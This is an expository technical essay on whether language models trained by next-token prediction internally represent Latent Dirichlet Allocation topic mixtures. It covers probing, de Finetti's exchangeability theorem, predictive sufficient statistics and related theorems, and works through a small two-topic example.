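# Do next-token-prediction language models recover latent topics? Theory, and tests against Latent Dirichlet Allocation

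## What a topic is in LDA, and what it would mean for a language model to recover one

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Most current ones are trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, from the text before it. This training doesn't include labels for what each passage is about. Yet when a model writes an article about hurricanes, it stays on that subject for paragraphs, which suggests that the network keeps some record of the subject.

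Topic models, an older family of statistical methods, define a document's subject exactly, as the proportions in which it draws on a limited set of topics. Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), introduced by Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), is a widely used topic model. The question here is whether a network trained only to predict tokens learns to represent those proportions in its internal state.

### How LDA generates a document

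In LDA a topic is a probability distribution over a fixed vocabulary of V words. A topic about medicine gives high probability to "doctor" and "patient" and very little to "orchestra". All the documents in a collection share the same K topics and differ in how much they use each one. LDA is a generative model, meaning that it consists of a random procedure for producing documents, which the analyst later tries to run backwards. The procedure has three steps:

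1. For each topic k from 1 to K, draw a topic-word distribution βₖ from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter η. This is a list of V probabilities, one per word, that sum to one.
2. For each document, draw a topic mixture θ from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. This is a list of K proportions that sum to one.
3. For each of the T word positions in the document, draw a topic at random according to θ, then draw a word from that topic's distribution.

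A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one, so each draw from it is a set of probabilities. In the basic version of LDA, Blei and colleagues treated β as a fixed table. In an extension, they drew β at random, because a fixed table fitted to one set of documents gives probability zero to any word those documents lack.

Given the mixture, the probability that any position holds the word w is a weighted average over topics:

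p(w | θ, β) = Σₖ θₖ βₖ(w)

Knowing a document's mixture of topics helps a great deal in predicting some words and very little in predicting others. Steyvers and Griffiths, in *Probabilistic Topic Models*, fitted 300 topics to more than 37,000 passages from educational materials. The word "medicine" has probability 0.027 in a topic on drug use and 0.017 in a topic on visits to the doctor. Its rate is therefore 0.022 in a document that draws equally on the two topics, and 0.026 in one that draws on them nine to one in favor of drug use, which is hardly different. The word "doctor" has probability 0.074 in the second topic and less than about 0.008 in the first, so its rate falls from around 0.04 to at most 0.015 between the same two documents.

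Shalizi (2024), in the teaching notes *Topic Models*, explains why each document needs its own mixture of topics by showing how two simpler designs fail. If each document used only one topic, long documents would show only K distinct patterns of word frequency, but even book-length texts all differ somewhat. If every word drew its topic from the same collection-wide proportions, all long documents would converge on one pattern. Drawing a separate θ for each document avoids both problems.

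The parameter α strongly affects how much the topic proportions vary between those draws. With five topics and the same α for each, every proportion averages 0.2 whatever α is. The figures below follow from the Dirichlet density.

| α (K = 5) | Standard deviation of each proportion | Documents in which one topic exceeds half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 58% |
| 1 | 0.16 | 31% |
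| 10 | 0.06 | almost none |

At α = 1, all topic mixtures are equally likely. Values below 1 favour mixtures dominated by a few topics, and values above 1 favour even mixtures. Steyvers and Griffiths suggest interpreting α as a prior count of the words from each topic, before any words in the document are observed. They report that α = 50/K works well on many collections. With their 300 topics, α is about 0.17, so the usual prior for real text favours documents that concentrate on a few topics. The parameter η plays the same role for the words within a topic, and they set it to 0.01.

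LDA ignores word order and treats a document as a bag of words, a count of how often each word occurs. In probability theory, such words are called exchangeable, and the theoretical argument in the next section relies on this property. Ignoring word order is tolerable for finding topics. Blei (2012), in *Probabilistic topic models*, points out that a reader can still tell that a shuffled article about genetics has something to do with genetics. But the model can assign the words of a single name to several different topics, as in Blei, Ng and Jordan's analysis of a news story about a donation by the William Randolph Hearst Foundation. Blei also regards the bag-of-words assumption as plainly unsuitable for generating language, which is what a language model does.

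### Fitting LDA to real text

With real documents, only the words are visible. The analyst has to infer β, θ and the topic behind each word. The ideal answer is the posterior, the probability distribution over these hidden quantities given the text. Nobody can compute it exactly for a collection of realistic size. Brute force would require summing over every possible assignment of topics to words, and a single document of 100 words with 20 topics has about 10¹³⁰ of those. Practitioners therefore approximate the posterior, mostly in one of two ways.

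Gibbs sampling starts by assigning every word in the collection to some topic and then revisits the words one at a time. At each visit it removes the word's current assignment and draws a new one. The probability of choosing topic k for an occurrence of word w is proportional to

(nₖ(w) + η) / (nₖ + Vη) × (mₖ + α)

where nₖ(w) counts how often word w currently sits in topic k across the collection, nₖ counts all the words in topic k, and mₖ counts the words of this document in topic k. The first factor favours topics that already contain the word, and the second favours topics that the document already uses. After many passes the assignments settle into approximate samples from the posterior, and their counts give estimates of β and θ.

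Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. It takes a family of simpler distributions, in which the hidden variables are independent, and adjusts their parameters to approximate the true posterior as closely as possible. The procedure converges to a local optimum, so the result can depend on where it starts. *Topic Models* (Blei and Lafferty, 2009) recommends building the initial topics from a few randomly chosen documents and restarting several times with different ones.

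The analyst must also choose K, the number of topics, before fitting standard LDA. Blei and Lafferty call this choice "a persistent problem". They also suggest trimming the vocabulary, for instance to the 10,000 terms that best distinguish documents, which removes common words such as "the".

The topics LDA finds usually look like subjects. The table shows topics from three fits. *Deep de Finetti* (Zhang, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) fitted 20 topics to WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Blei, Ng and Jordan fitted 100 topics to 16,000 Associated Press stories, and Blei's 2012 article uses 100 topics from 17,000 articles in the journal *Science*. In each case the researchers added the label by hand after looking at the words.

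| Collection | Label | Top-ranked words |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | Weather | storm, hurricane, km, winds, damage, island, depression |
| WikiText-103 | Politics | state, school, government, university, states, united, national |
| Associated Press | Education | school, students, schools, education, teachers, high, public, teacher, Bennett, Manigat, Namphy |
| *Science* | Genetics | human, genome, dna, genetic, genes, sequence, gene |

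The labels make the topics look slightly more coherent than they are. The "Politics" topic includes words for schools and universities. Manigat and Namphy, in the "Education" topic, were Haitian presidents of the 1980s, and "Haiti" appears a few places further down the list. Presumably the fit merged two news subjects that a human editor would have kept apart. In a footnote to their paper, Blei and colleagues make "no epistemological claims" for topics beyond their usefulness in representing distributions over words. Blei and Lafferty warn that a fit will produce patterns whether or not they are "naturally" there, and that a different starting point will produce different ones.

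In research on language models, "the topic mixture of this document" can mean two different things. If an experimenter generated the document with LDA, the mixture θ has a true value, which the experimenter drew. For a Wikipedia article, θ is an estimate that depends on the number of topics K, the vocabulary, the approximation method and the random seed, so a network's result can differ from it without being wrong.

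### Next-token prediction, hidden states and probes

LDA and a language model both assign probabilities to documents, but people build them for different purposes. *LLM Reading Tea Leaves* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) says that topic models are meant mainly to produce meaningful topics and readable summaries of documents, rather than to predict words. A language model is trained only to predict the next token, and it produces no list of topics.

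In next-token prediction, the network reads a document from left to right and at each position outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its computations, to raise the probability of the token that came next. Multiplying the conditional probabilities of the document's tokens gives the probability of the whole document. GPT-2 and Llama 2, two of the models that Zhang and colleagues examined, were trained this way. In masked prediction, a variant, training hides some tokens at random and the network fills them in from the words on both sides. BERT, the best-known example, was also in the study and serves as a comparison because it is not a next-token predictor.

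At every position, the network converts its input into a list of numbers called a hidden state (several papers call it an embedding), which it uses to compute next-token probabilities. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the list has 768 entries. Zheng, Vafa and Blei (2023), in *Revisiting Topic-Guided Language Models*, describe the older recurrent design, which computes each hidden state from the current word and the previous hidden state. That one vector must therefore carry forward everything the network retains of the document. Transformers, the design behind GPT-2 and nearly all its successors, can look back at earlier positions directly and compute a hidden state at each of many layers. In both designs, a simple final step turns the last hidden state into next-token probabilities, so that vector must contain everything the network has computed about the next token.

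The individual entries of a hidden state are rarely interpretable, so researchers use a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from the hidden states while the network itself stays frozen. To probe for topics, Zhang and colleagues first obtained a topic mixture θ for each document. They then ran the document through the language model and took either the last token's hidden state or the average over all tokens. From this they trained a linear classifier to predict θ. The classifier computes K weighted sums of the hidden state's entries and converts them into proportions. They tested it on documents that were not used to train it. One measure is accuracy, the share of documents where the probe's largest topic matches the largest topic in θ. Other measures compare the full mixtures, which is stricter because a probe can get the largest topic right and the other proportions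 wrong.

The probe is deliberately weak because a large network trained on the hidden states could learn to do topic modelling by itself, and its success would reveal little about the language model. A linear probe can only reweight the numbers already in the hidden state. This limits how much the probe can learn by itself but doesn't rule it out, since going from 768 numbers to 20 topics still takes about 15,000 adjustable weights.

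### Four claims in the word "recover"

When a probe of this kind succeeds, it is natural to report that the language model has recovered the topics. The sentence can mean at least four things:

1. Decoding: a simple probe can read a document's topic mixture from the network's hidden states.
2. Training: the mixture is there because of what the network learned from predicting tokens.
3. Use: the network relies on the mixture when it predicts the next token.
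4. Identity: the topics in the network are the same topics that LDA finds.

A good probe score on new documents is enough to establish the decoding claim, but that claim is weaker than it sounds. Under LDA, once the topics are fixed, a document's word counts contain all the information it provides about its topic mixture θ. Any representation that roughly tracks the word counts therefore carries information about θ, even if it contains nothing resembling a topic. A poor score doesn't show that the mixture is absent, since the network could store it in a form that no linear probe can read.

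To support the training claim, a study needs to compare the trained network with an untrained baseline. The standard method is to apply the same probe to the same architecture with random weights. Even random weights map different words to different vectors, and a probe can exploit that. Zheng and colleagues ran this comparison on an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, using as their target the topic proportions from TDLM, a hybrid of a topic model and a language model. On Associated Press articles, the probe explained 62% of the variance in those proportions with the trained network and 13% with the random one. On film reviews, the figures were 40% and 2%. Only the gap between the two scores can be credited to training, so a study that reports just the trained network's score supports only the decoding claim.

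The use claim is causal, and a probe cannot establish it because a hidden state can contain information that doesn't affect the output. One way to support the claim is to intervene, by changing the part of the hidden state that carries the topic and checking whether the next-token probabilities move toward that topic's words. Another is to argue from theory. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (2024) starts from the observation that the hidden state of a perfect next-token predictor should contain a predictive sufficient statistic, a summary of the past that predicts the next token as well as the whole past does. In documents generated by LDA with known topics, earlier words help predict the next one only through what they reveal about θ, so the summary must contain at least some information about the mixture, though how much is less obvious.

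Zheng and colleagues compared plain LSTMs with hybrids of matching size that also receive an explicit topic vector, and generally found that the hybrids predicted no better. On the Associated Press articles, the hybrid TDLM reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) of 53.7, against 53.5 for the LSTM without topics. Their explanation is that the LSTM already holds some topic information and that the task doesn't require the exact topic vector. The first part fits well with the use claim. The second suggests that a network may predict well with only a coarse version of θ. We can't tell from the perplexities alone how much weight each part deserves.

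The identity claim is the hardest to test on natural text, because the usual probe is trained to predict LDA's mixtures and so can only give results in terms of LDA's topics. Zhang and colleagues fitted LDA to the same collections with K = 20 and again with K = 100, and probes on the trained networks recovered both sets of mixtures much better than probes on an untrained one. Since each network is unlikely to contain both exactly 20 topics and exactly 100, its hidden states more likely hold information about subject matter that can be divided up in many ways, and the probe finds whichever division it was trained to find. Zhang and colleagues write that their LDA model is "unlikely to match" the topic analysis inside the networks. Synthetic documents help to some extent, because the experimenter knows their true topics. For natural text, the evidence would have to come from methods that extract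 topics from the network without using LDA as the target, and only afterwards compare them with LDA's topics.

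## The argument from exchangeability: why predicting the next word should require the topic mixture

In *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang and colleagues expected language models to represent topics because of a theorem about exchangeable sequences that Bruno de Finetti proved around 1930. If the words of a document are exchangeable, the best possible prediction of the next word averages the predictions from every topic mixture the document might have, weighting each mixture by its probability given the words so far. The last hidden state of a model that predicts this well must contain the information needed to compute that average.

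For documents generated by LDA, the claim about the best prediction is a mathematical fact. The hidden state must then contain less of the posterior on θ than one might expect, though exactly how much is harder to work out.

### De Finetti's theorem

A sequence of words is exchangeable if reordering the words doesn't change its probability, so "a a b", "a b a" and "b a a" are equally probable. This is a weaker condition than independence. Bernardo and Smith (2000) point out in *Modelling*, a chapter of their textbook on Bayesian theory, that when observations are independent, past ones carry no information about future ones. The words of an LDA document do carry information about each other as long as θ is unknown. If "patient" has appeared twice, the document probably draws on a medical topic, so "doctor" is more likely to appear. The document is still exchangeable because LDA draws every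 word by the same procedure from the same θ.

In LDA the hidden mixture comes first and exchangeability follows from it. De Finetti's theorem goes the other way, from exchangeability to a hidden quantity. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, state it for an infinite sequence x₁, x₂, … whose probabilities survive any finite reordering. As such a sequence gets longer, the relative frequencies of its words settle on a limit F. This limit is a probability distribution over the vocabulary, and it can differ from one sequence to the next. The probability of the first n words is

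p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ F(x₁) F(x₂) ⋯ F(xₙ) π(F) dF

where π, the prior, is the probability distribution of F. The formula describes a procedure: draw a word distribution F at random from π, then draw every word independently from F. Only one π fits a given exchangeable source.

The theorem holds even if nobody carried out this procedure. Fortini and Petrone give the example of drawing balls, with replacement, from an urn whose mix of colours is unknown. An observer who regards the order of the draws as uninformative assigns the same probabilities as someone who believes that a random process chose the mix beforehand. The mix was in fact fixed, and the prior describes only the observer's information. Likewise, any predictor whose predictions are exchangeable, including a language model, behaves as if it had a prior and updated it, whatever its internal computation. The theorem alone therefore constrains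 a network's outputs but not its hidden states.

LDA's topics come from an assumption it adds to exchangeability. Exchangeability gives each document a hidden F, a list of V probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. LDA also requires F to be a mixture of K topics, F(w) = Σₖ θₖ βₖ(w). With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 20 topics, this cuts the unknowns for each document from 9,999 to 19. An exchangeable source without this restriction may have no topics to recover, and a network could predict it very well just by counting words.

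### From the theorem to the next word

The next-word probability follows from the theorem in four lines:

1. p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁, …, xₙ₊₁) / p(x₁, …, xₙ). This is the definition of a conditional probability.
2. = ∫ F(xₙ₊₁) F(x₁) ⋯ F(xₙ) π(F) dF / p(x₁, …, xₙ). The theorem, applied to n + 1 words, gives the numerator.
3. = ∫ F(xₙ₊₁) × [F(x₁) ⋯ F(xₙ) π(F) / p(x₁, …, xₙ)] dF. The denominator doesn't depend on F, so it can move inside the integral.
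4. = ∫ F(xₙ₊₁) π(F | x₁, …, xₙ) dF. By Bayes' rule, the expression in brackets is the posterior on F.

The last line is the posterior predictive distribution. It averages the predictions under every candidate F, weighted by the posterior. Fortini and Petrone write the probability of the next word as the posterior mean of F at that word.

Under LDA with known topics, F depends on θ in a particularly simple way, as a weighted sum. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so

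p(w | x₁, …, xₙ) = Σₖ E[θₖ | x₁, …, xₙ] βₖ(w)

where E[θₖ | x₁, …, xₙ] is the posterior mean of the proportion of topic k. The next-word distribution therefore depends on the context only through K posterior means. How spread out the posterior is, and whether it has one peak or two, makes no difference to the next word.

Training pushes a network towards these probabilities. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next word. If the true probabilities are p and the network outputs q, the average loss exceeds its minimum by Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w)), which is zero only when q equals p. A network with enough capacity, data and training would therefore output the posterior predictive distribution.

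To predict the next word well, a language model would need to combine the topics β and the prior parameter α, which it can store in its weights, with each document's topic mixture θ, which it has to work out from the context. Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, compare pretraining with empirical Bayes, the method of choosing the prior that makes the observed data most probable.

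The same derivation works for masked prediction, since nothing in it depends on the missing word being the last one. For a document with a gap at position i,

p(xᵢ | all other words) = ∫ F(xᵢ) π(F | all other words) dF

In an exchangeable document of T words, predicting one masked word from all the others is equivalent to predicting the next word after T − 1 words. A left-to-right model must average correctly over the possible topic mixtures at every context length, including zero, while a masked model is trained mainly on nearly complete documents. Left-to-right predictions also multiply into a probability for the whole document, and any set of them defines exactly one joint distribution. Masked training usually scores each hidden word separately, and the resulting predictions need not be consistent with any single distribution over documents. In this sense masked prediction is the less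 expressive objective, although a perfect masked predictor of LDA documents would still need the posterior mean of θ.

### A worked example with two topics

Suppose there are only four words, a, b, c and d, and two topics, β₁ = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and β₂ = (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4). Let θ now be a single number, the weight of topic 1, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely at the start. The word probabilities given θ are

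- p(a | θ) = 0.1 + 0.3θ
- p(b | θ) = 0.2 + 0.1θ
- p(c | θ) = 0.3 − 0.1θ
- p(d | θ) = 0.4 − 0.3θ

After the context "a a b", the posterior on θ is proportional to (0.1 + 0.3θ)²(0.2 + 0.1θ). Integrating this expression from 0 to 1 gives 0.01875, the probability of the context. Integrating θ times the expression over the same range gives 0.01313. Dividing the second integral by the first gives the posterior mean, about 0.700. Substituting 0.700 for θ in the four formulas gives the predictions in the last row.

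| Context | Posterior mean of θ | Next: a | Next: b | Next: c | Next: d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| a | 0.600 | 0.280 | 0.260 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| a a | 0.679 | 0.304 | 0.268 | 0.232 | 0.196 |
| a a b | 0.700 | 0.310 | 0.270 | 0.230 | 0.190 |

The b moves the mean much less than either a did, because b is only one and a half times as likely under topic 1 as under topic 2, whereas a is four times as likely. The predicted probability of a also stays well below the 0.4 it would have under topic 1 alone, because a wide range of mixtures is still plausible after three words.

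Under exchangeability, reordering the words doesn't change the probability of the sequence. The predictions in the table give "a a b" a probability of 0.25 × 0.28 × 0.268, or 0.01875. The successive predictions for "b a a" are different (0.25, 0.26 and 0.288), but their product is also 0.01875.

The exact predictions determine the posterior mean, which in this example is (p(a) − 0.1) / 0.3. Since the predictions are a function of the model's last hidden state, a perfect next-word predictor must have the posterior mean in that state in some form. This does not guarantee that a linear probe could recover it, because the network's final step is not linear in the probabilities.

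This recovery works only if the topics are linearly independent, meaning that no topic's word probabilities are a weighted sum of the others'. Suppose we add a third topic that gives each word probability 0.25. A document drawn entirely from it has the same word probabilities as one split equally between topics 1 and 2. No amount of text could show which mixture produced it, and a model could predict perfectly without distinguishing the two.

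### How much of the posterior the hidden state needs

*What Should Embeddings Embed?* turns the argument into a more general one about predictive sufficient statistics. The 2024 preprint sets out three kinds of source in which such a summary is easy to name:

- Exchangeable data. A sufficient statistic for the hidden parameter is enough. For repeated coin tosses, this is the number of heads together with the number of tosses.
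- Latent state models, such as hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes from step to step and each item depends on the current state. The posterior over the next state is enough.
- Discrete hypotheses, where one of a list of possible distributions generates the whole sequence. The posterior over the list is enough.

This extends the reasoning to sources that are not exchangeable, since word order matters in text produced by a hidden Markov model. Storing the whole posterior is enough for a network to predict perfectly, but it is not necessary. A network that stored less could predict just as well, provided that what it left out never affected the next word.

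This can happen in LDA. In the two-topic example, the contexts "a d" and "b c" and the empty context all give a posterior mean of 0.5 and predict every word with probability 0.25. Their posteriors differ, though, so adding an "a" to each context makes their predictions differ.

| Context | Posterior mean | Posterior variance | Mean after a further "a" | Probability of yet another "a" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
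| none | 0.500 | 0.083 | 0.600 | 0.280 |
| b c | 0.500 | 0.082 | 0.599 | 0.280 |
| a d | 0.500 | 0.074 | 0.589 | 0.277 |

The words "a" and "d" are strong evidence about θ in opposite directions, so seeing both makes extreme mixtures less plausible. "b" and "c" are weak evidence and leave the posterior almost flat. A narrower posterior moves less when new evidence arrives. Another "a" raises the posterior mean of θ by 0.3 times the posterior variance, divided by 0.25, the probability of "a" before it was observed.

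A summary that kept only the posterior mean would treat "a d" and "b c" as the same context. It would still give the correct probabilities for the next word after either context, but it couldn't give the correct probabilities for the next two words together. The probability that the next two words are both "a" is 0.0692 after "a d" and 0.0699 after "b c".

Whether the hidden state must hold the whole posterior thus depends on what it must predict. In the notebook page *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes*, two histories count as predictively equivalent only if they give the same distribution over the entire future. By that standard, "a d" and "b c" are not equivalent. Ye and Namkoong make a related point when they equate uncertainty about the hidden parameter with uncertainty about a long future sequence rather than its next element.

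The preprint of *What Should Embeddings Embed?* conflates the two standards. It defines a summary s as predictive sufficient if p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) = p(xₙ₊₁ | s), a condition on the next item only. Its proposition is that if a network maps an exchangeable sequence to a hidden state, and maps that state to exact next-item probabilities at every length n, then the hidden state is a sufficient statistic in the full sense and determines the posterior on the parameters.

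The proof cites a theorem in Bernardo and Smith's book that predictive and parametric sufficiency are equivalent. But Bernardo and Smith define predictive sufficiency more strictly than the proof does, because they require a summary of past observations to preserve the joint probabilities of any number of future ones.

Under the preprint's weaker definition, the two-topic example is a counterexample to the proposition as worded. If the hidden state is the posterior mean of θ, the four formulas turn it into exact next-word probabilities at every length. But "a d" and "b c" have the same hidden state and different posteriors. The proposition would hold if the hidden state had to determine the probabilities of all future words.

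The problem doesn't arise in the coin-toss, Gaussian and exponential models on which the preprint tests the idea, because in each of them the exact distribution of the next item and the number of items so far together determine the posterior. The abstract of the 2025 published version describes topics as a case where the predictive sufficient statistic is "difficult to identify".

It is difficult because the posterior on θ depends on the word counts. In the two-topic example, two contexts give the same posterior only if all four counts agree, so storing the whole posterior would amount to storing the document's exact bag of words. With a realistic vocabulary, that would mean thousands of counts, whereas predicting the next word requires only K posterior means.

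The posterior mean determines the whole posterior in two situations. The first is a collection in which every document uses a single topic. The topic mixture θ then has only K possible values, and the posterior mean of θₖ is the probability that the document belongs to topic k, so the K means together give the full posterior. LDA comes close to this case when α is small and most documents draw heavily on one topic.

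In the other situation, a recurrent network computes its next hidden state from only the current one and the new word. If "a d" and "b c" led to the same hidden state, then "a d a" and "b c a" would also share one, and the network's next prediction would be wrong for at least one of them. By the same reasoning, for a recurrent network to predict perfectly however long the document continued, any two contexts with different posteriors on F would have to lead to different hidden states.

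A transformer, by contrast, can reread its context. When the further "a" arrives, it can compute the new posterior mean directly from the earlier positions, whether they held "a d" or "b c". The variance, or the counts behind it, can therefore stay spread over those positions. For transformers, then, the argument establishes only that a perfect predictor's last hidden state at each position contains the posterior mean of θ, which the current prediction requires.

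Even a recurrent network has little to gain from learning the rest of the posterior. If it uses the correct prediction for "b c a" when the context is "a d a", its average loss rises by about 0.00004 nats. A network that ignored topics and predicted 0.25 for every word after "a a b" would raise its average loss by about 0.016 nats, roughly 400 times as much. This is a toy example, but it suggests that training rewards an approximate posterior mean far more strongly than it rewards the finer details.

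Networks may nevertheless store more than they need to predict the next item. The preprint describes a three-layer transformer trained on sequences of numbers, each sequence drawn from a Gaussian distribution with its own unknown mean and spread. Its training loss was lowest when it predicted the mean of the numbers so far, which can be calculated without knowing the distribution's spread. Yet a linear probe on the last hidden state could decode both the distribution's mean and its spread. The probe could also decode the mean and variance of the posterior on these parameters, and it did better with an extra layer. To test whether the network had memorised its input, the researchers tried to read the first ten numbers from the hidden state at the tenth position. The probe recovered the tenth number perfectly but the other nine only roughly, about as accurately as one could estimate them from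 their distribution.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, a 2024 post on hidden-state sources, reports that transformers trained on next-token prediction represent how beliefs about the source's hidden state change as more tokens arrive. Together these results make it plausible that a transformer trained on LDA documents would encode some information about its uncertainty as well as the posterior mean. The theory doesn't require it to encode uncertainty, so only experiments can settle whether it does.

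### From exchangeable sequences to real text

Real text is not exchangeable. Fortini, Ladelli and Regazzini (2000), in *Exchangeability, Predictive Distributions and Parametric Models*, proved that a set of next-item predictions comes from an exchangeable distribution exactly when two conditions hold. The prediction must depend only on which items have occurred and how often, and after any context, the next two items must be as probable in one order as in the other. English violates both conditions, so a language model that satisfied them would predict it poorly. The likely continuation after "dog", "bites" and "man" depends on the order of those words, and "New York" is far more common than "York New".

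Zhang and colleagues accept that syntax makes text non-exchangeable, but they consider exchangeability a reasonable starting assumption for topic structure. That seems right as a description of topics, but it isn't enough for the theorem to apply to text. The theorem requires the whole sequence of observations to be exchangeable, so it doesn't cover a sequence whose topic structure is exchangeable but whose syntax depends on order.

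Real text also differs from LDA in that the rest of the context still helps predict the next word once the topic mixture is known. After "the patient was referred to a", the next word depends on the grammar and the people already mentioned, as well as the topic. The general argument from predictive sufficiency still implies that the last hidden state must hold everything needed to predict the next word. The topic is one part of this, and its importance varies by position. After "in order", the next word is very likely "to" whether the article is about medicine or music, so a transformer could leave the topic out of its last hidden state at that position and retrieve it when predicting the next noun.

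Ye and Namkoong don't expect tokens to be exchangeable. They apply de Finetti's theorem only to larger units whose order really is arbitrary, such as documents or question-and-answer pairs. This assumption is much safer, but it changes the hidden quantity. If the units are whole documents, the theorem yields whatever the documents in a collection have in common. In LDA, that would be the set of topics β, but not the mixture θ, which is specific to each document.

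The theorem also assumes a sequence that could go on forever, but documents end. Bernardo and Smith give an example that, adapted to words, is a three-word document that always contains two a's and one b, with all three orders equally likely. The document is exchangeable, but "a" has probability 2/3 as the first word and only 1/2 after another "a", because one "a" and one "b" remain. Under de Finetti's formula, seeing a word first can never make it less likely to come next, so no prior on F reproduces these probabilities.

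De Finetti's formula is only approximate for some finite documents, but the error is small when the document is long. The words of any exchangeable document of length T behave like draws without replacement from an urn of T words. Drawing with replacement would make the formula exact, and the results would differ only if the same item in the urn were drawn twice. For the first ten words of a 1,000-word document, the chance of that is under 5%. The formula is already exact for LDA documents, because the process that generates them can continue indefinitely.

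The usual way to relax the assumption about word order is partial exchangeability, which also goes back to de Finetti. Each observation has a label, and only observations with the same label are interchangeable. In Bernardo and Smith's example, two people toss a drawing pin, one making the odd-numbered tosses and the other the even-numbered ones. The odd tosses are exchangeable among themselves, and so are the even ones, but the series as a whole is not exchangeable. In text, the label might be a word's part of speech, so that nouns could trade places with nouns but not with verbs.

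Another form of exchangeability gives two sequences the same probability if they start with the same word and contain the same adjacent pairs equally often. If the sequence also keeps returning to its starting word, the hidden quantity is a Markov chain, a table giving the probability of each word given the word before it. Predicting the next word then means averaging over a posterior on such tables.

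Fortini and colleagues write that results for exchangeable observations generally extend to partially exchangeable ones "almost directly". As support for topics in language models, however, this is only a plausibility argument. Bernardo and Smith decline to give partial exchangeability a single formal definition because observations can depart from full symmetry in so many ways. Each form needs its own theorem, so applying one to English would require specifying which form English satisfies. The Markov version is too simple, since a word depends on more than the one before it, yet with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens its transition table already has 2.5 billion entries. A document of ordinary length would provide almost no information about most of them without strong prior assumptions about how they are related.

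Even a suitable form of the theorem would yield whatever stays constant through a document and affects its words, which includes the author's style, the genre, the dialect and the intended audience as well as the subject matter. A network could represent all of these and predict well without separating the subject from the rest the way LDA does.

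## Theorems on how training exposes topics to a linear probe, and where a transformer stores them

A perfect next-word predictor must encode the posterior mean of θ in its last hidden state, but the exchangeability argument doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read it. For documents drawn from a topic model, researchers have proved that some training objectives make the posterior linearly readable. Several of these proofs concern objectives other than next-token prediction, and the strongest apply to a network's outputs rather than its hidden states. Other theorems show where in a transformer's weights training stores the topics.

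### Matching the halves of a document

Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2020), in *Contrastive estimation reveals topic posterior information to linear models*, studied contrastive training, in which a network learns to tell pairs that belong together from random pairs. The network receives two half-documents, x and x′. Half the time they come from the same document, and otherwise from two different ones. The network outputs f, its estimate of the probability that they belong together, and training minimises the squared error. By Bayes' rule, the best possible f satisfies

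f / (1 − f) = p(x, x′) / (p(x) p(x′))

This ratio exceeds 1 when x′ is more likely to occur alongside x than alongside a random half-document. Tosh and colleagues represent a document by its ratio with each of a fixed list of reference texts, which they call landmarks.

Suppose first that every document uses a single topic. The two halves are independent once the topic is known, so the ratio for a landmark l is

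Σₖ p(topic k | x) × p(l | topic k) / p(l)

Only the first factor depends on the document, so each ratio is a weighted sum of the K posterior probabilities, with the same weights for every document. With enough varied landmarks, a linear map recovers the posterior from the ratios.

When documents mix topics, the same algebra gives posterior averages of products of topic proportions, and longer landmarks give products of more proportions. The general theorem is that, for a suitable set of landmarks, the posterior average of any degree-d polynomial in θ is a linear function of the ratios. It assumes that each topic has an anchor word, a word that no other topic produces, and that the prior allows documents that use every topic. For 20 topics, the proof needs 21 landmarks at degree 1, 231 at degree 2 and 1,771 at degree 3.

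In the two-topic example from the previous section, the contexts "a d" and "b c" have the same posterior mean, and both have a ratio of exactly 1 with the landmark "a". With the longer landmark "a a", the ratios are 0.988 and 0.999, so the representation separates the two contexts.

Using so many landmarks is impractical, so Tosh and colleagues used a different representation in their experiments on news articles. They trained a network to turn each half of an article into a vector, with the inner product of the two vectors estimating the logarithm of the ratio r, and kept the vector for the first half. They justify this by approximating log r as r − 1. The approximation is good when r is near 1, but at r = 10 the two values are 2.3 and 9. The theorem therefore applies only approximately to this representation, and language models have a very similar problem.

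### Predicting hidden words

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding The Robustness of Self-supervised Learning Through Topic Modeling*, proved a similar result for a task much closer to language modelling. They hide t random words of a document and train a network, using the usual logarithmic loss, to output a probability for every possible sequence of t words given the rest of the document. Their theorem allows any prior on θ and requires only that the K topics be linearly independent. The two-topic example has no anchor words but meets this condition.

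If the network reaches the lowest possible loss, the posterior mean of any polynomial in θ of degree at most t is a linear function of the network's output. For t = 1, the best output is the weighted sum from the previous section, Σₖ E[θₖ | x] βₖ(w). Multiplying this output by a fixed matrix, the pseudo-inverse of the topic-word matrix, gives the posterior means E[θₖ | x].

For t = 2, the output includes the probability that both hidden words are "a". In the two-topic example this equals

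E[(0.1 + 0.3θ)² | x] = 0.01 + 0.06 E[θ | x] + 0.09 E[θ² | x]

A linear readout can combine this with the other outputs to obtain E[θ² | x]. Computing the posterior variance also requires subtracting the square of the mean, which is not a linear operation. With a vocabulary of 5,000 words, such a network would have 25 million outputs, one for each pair of words, but with 20 topics they all depend on at most 400 distinct quantities.

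A language model outputs probabilities for one token at a time, so t = 1 and the theorem guarantees only the posterior mean. The model assigns a probability to each pair of future words, but it must take the first word as input and compute a new output before it can predict the second, so no single output vector contains the pair probabilities that would reveal E[θ² | x].

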